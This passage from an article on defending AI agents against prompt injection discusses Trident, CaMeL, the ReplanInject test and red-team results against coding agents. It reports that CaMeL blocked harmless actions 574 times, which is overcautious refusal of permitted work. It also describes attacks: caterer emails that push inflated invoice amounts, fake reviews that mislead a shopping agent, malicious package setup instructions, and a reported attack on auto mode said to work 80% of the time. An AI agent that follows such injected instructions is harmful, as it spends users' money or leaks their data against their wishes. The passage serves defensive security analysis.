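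Some widely used agents leave it to users to limit what the agent can do. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, the open-source assistant OpenClaw can run its tools in an isolated environment, but users have to turn this on, and its documentation warns that the isolation isn't perfect.

### Tasks that limits can't protect

Many useful agents need all three parts of the trifecta. An agent that books a trip reads travel sites, has access to the user's personal details and submits forms. A coding agent works on private code, reads outside documentation and downloads packages. Removing any of these abilities would make the agent much less useful.

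Fixed plans fail when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. *Trident* gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email by paying the invoice and handling whatever else the caterer needs. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on outside content in this way, so *Trident* introduces a new test, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks do. Without any attacks, CaMeL completed 7% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 9% with Sonnet 4.5. Across all 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, it blocked a harmless action 574 times because the action depended on untrusted data. The unprotected GPT-4.1 agent was useful, but 68% of attacks on it succeeded.

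Trident tries to let the email influence the plan by a measured amount. One model plans without reading the email, another reads it but has no powers, and a third writes the rules using only trusted information. The planner can ask the reader only questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no, or which of three suppliers sent the invoice. A choice among k answers conveys log₂ k bits. If everything the planner learns from untrusted content adds up to b bits, an attacker can steer the agent into at most

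2ᵇ

different courses of action, other things being equal.

Even with the limit on bits, a typical ReplanInject run used roughly 24 to 36, which allows between 17 million and 69 billion courses of action. One bit is enough for an attacker if the rules permit something harmful. The researchers credit their results to the hidden text, the rules and the user's review, not to the limit on bits. In the caterer example, the agent may pay only an account already on file, up to a maximum. An email with new bank details therefore fails, but one with an inflated amount could succeed.

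Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. No attacks succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, while 3.4% to 4.8% succeeded if the user approved everything. If users caught only 13.6% of bad requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 would fall from 4.1% to about 3.5%.

On tasks such as "do what this email says", the rate was much higher, at 14% to 28% with every request approved. The user has asked the agent to follow a stranger's instructions, so no rule can always separate the instructions the user wanted from those an attacker added. Unless the user notices the attacker's instruction, the model has to recognize that it doesn't fit what the user would want.

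False content can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. An agent comparing toasters may recommend a bad one because of fake reviews, and Trident's rules don't check whether a review is true. They also don't prevent a misleading summary, since writing one involves no forbidden action. Xu and colleagues likewise excluded 20 AgentDojo attacks from CapLite's guarantee because the attacker only wanted the agent to include a particular sentence in its answer. Training a model to ignore hidden commands won't necessarily help with a plausible lie. A company can check an invoice against its own records, which is safer than trusting any model's judgment, but a shopper has no record of which reviews are honest.

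Where an agent has to keep broad powers, the model's own resistance can provide most of the protection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test auto mode, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. But only about 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models themselves stopped nearly all the attacks. The checks made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where the success rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with automatic review.

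The testers had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attackers who target the current system can do better. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Willison had already worried about malicious software packages whose setup instructions look like any others. A coding agent often has to follow setup instructions to do its job, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would recognize the malicious ones.

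Willison suggests giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that anyone who steals them gains little. This works during development, but an agent that repairs a live service needs access to that service. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes of this kind themselves, but a reviewer who has already approved 50 requests may miss a dangerous one, leaving the model's own resistance as the only protection.
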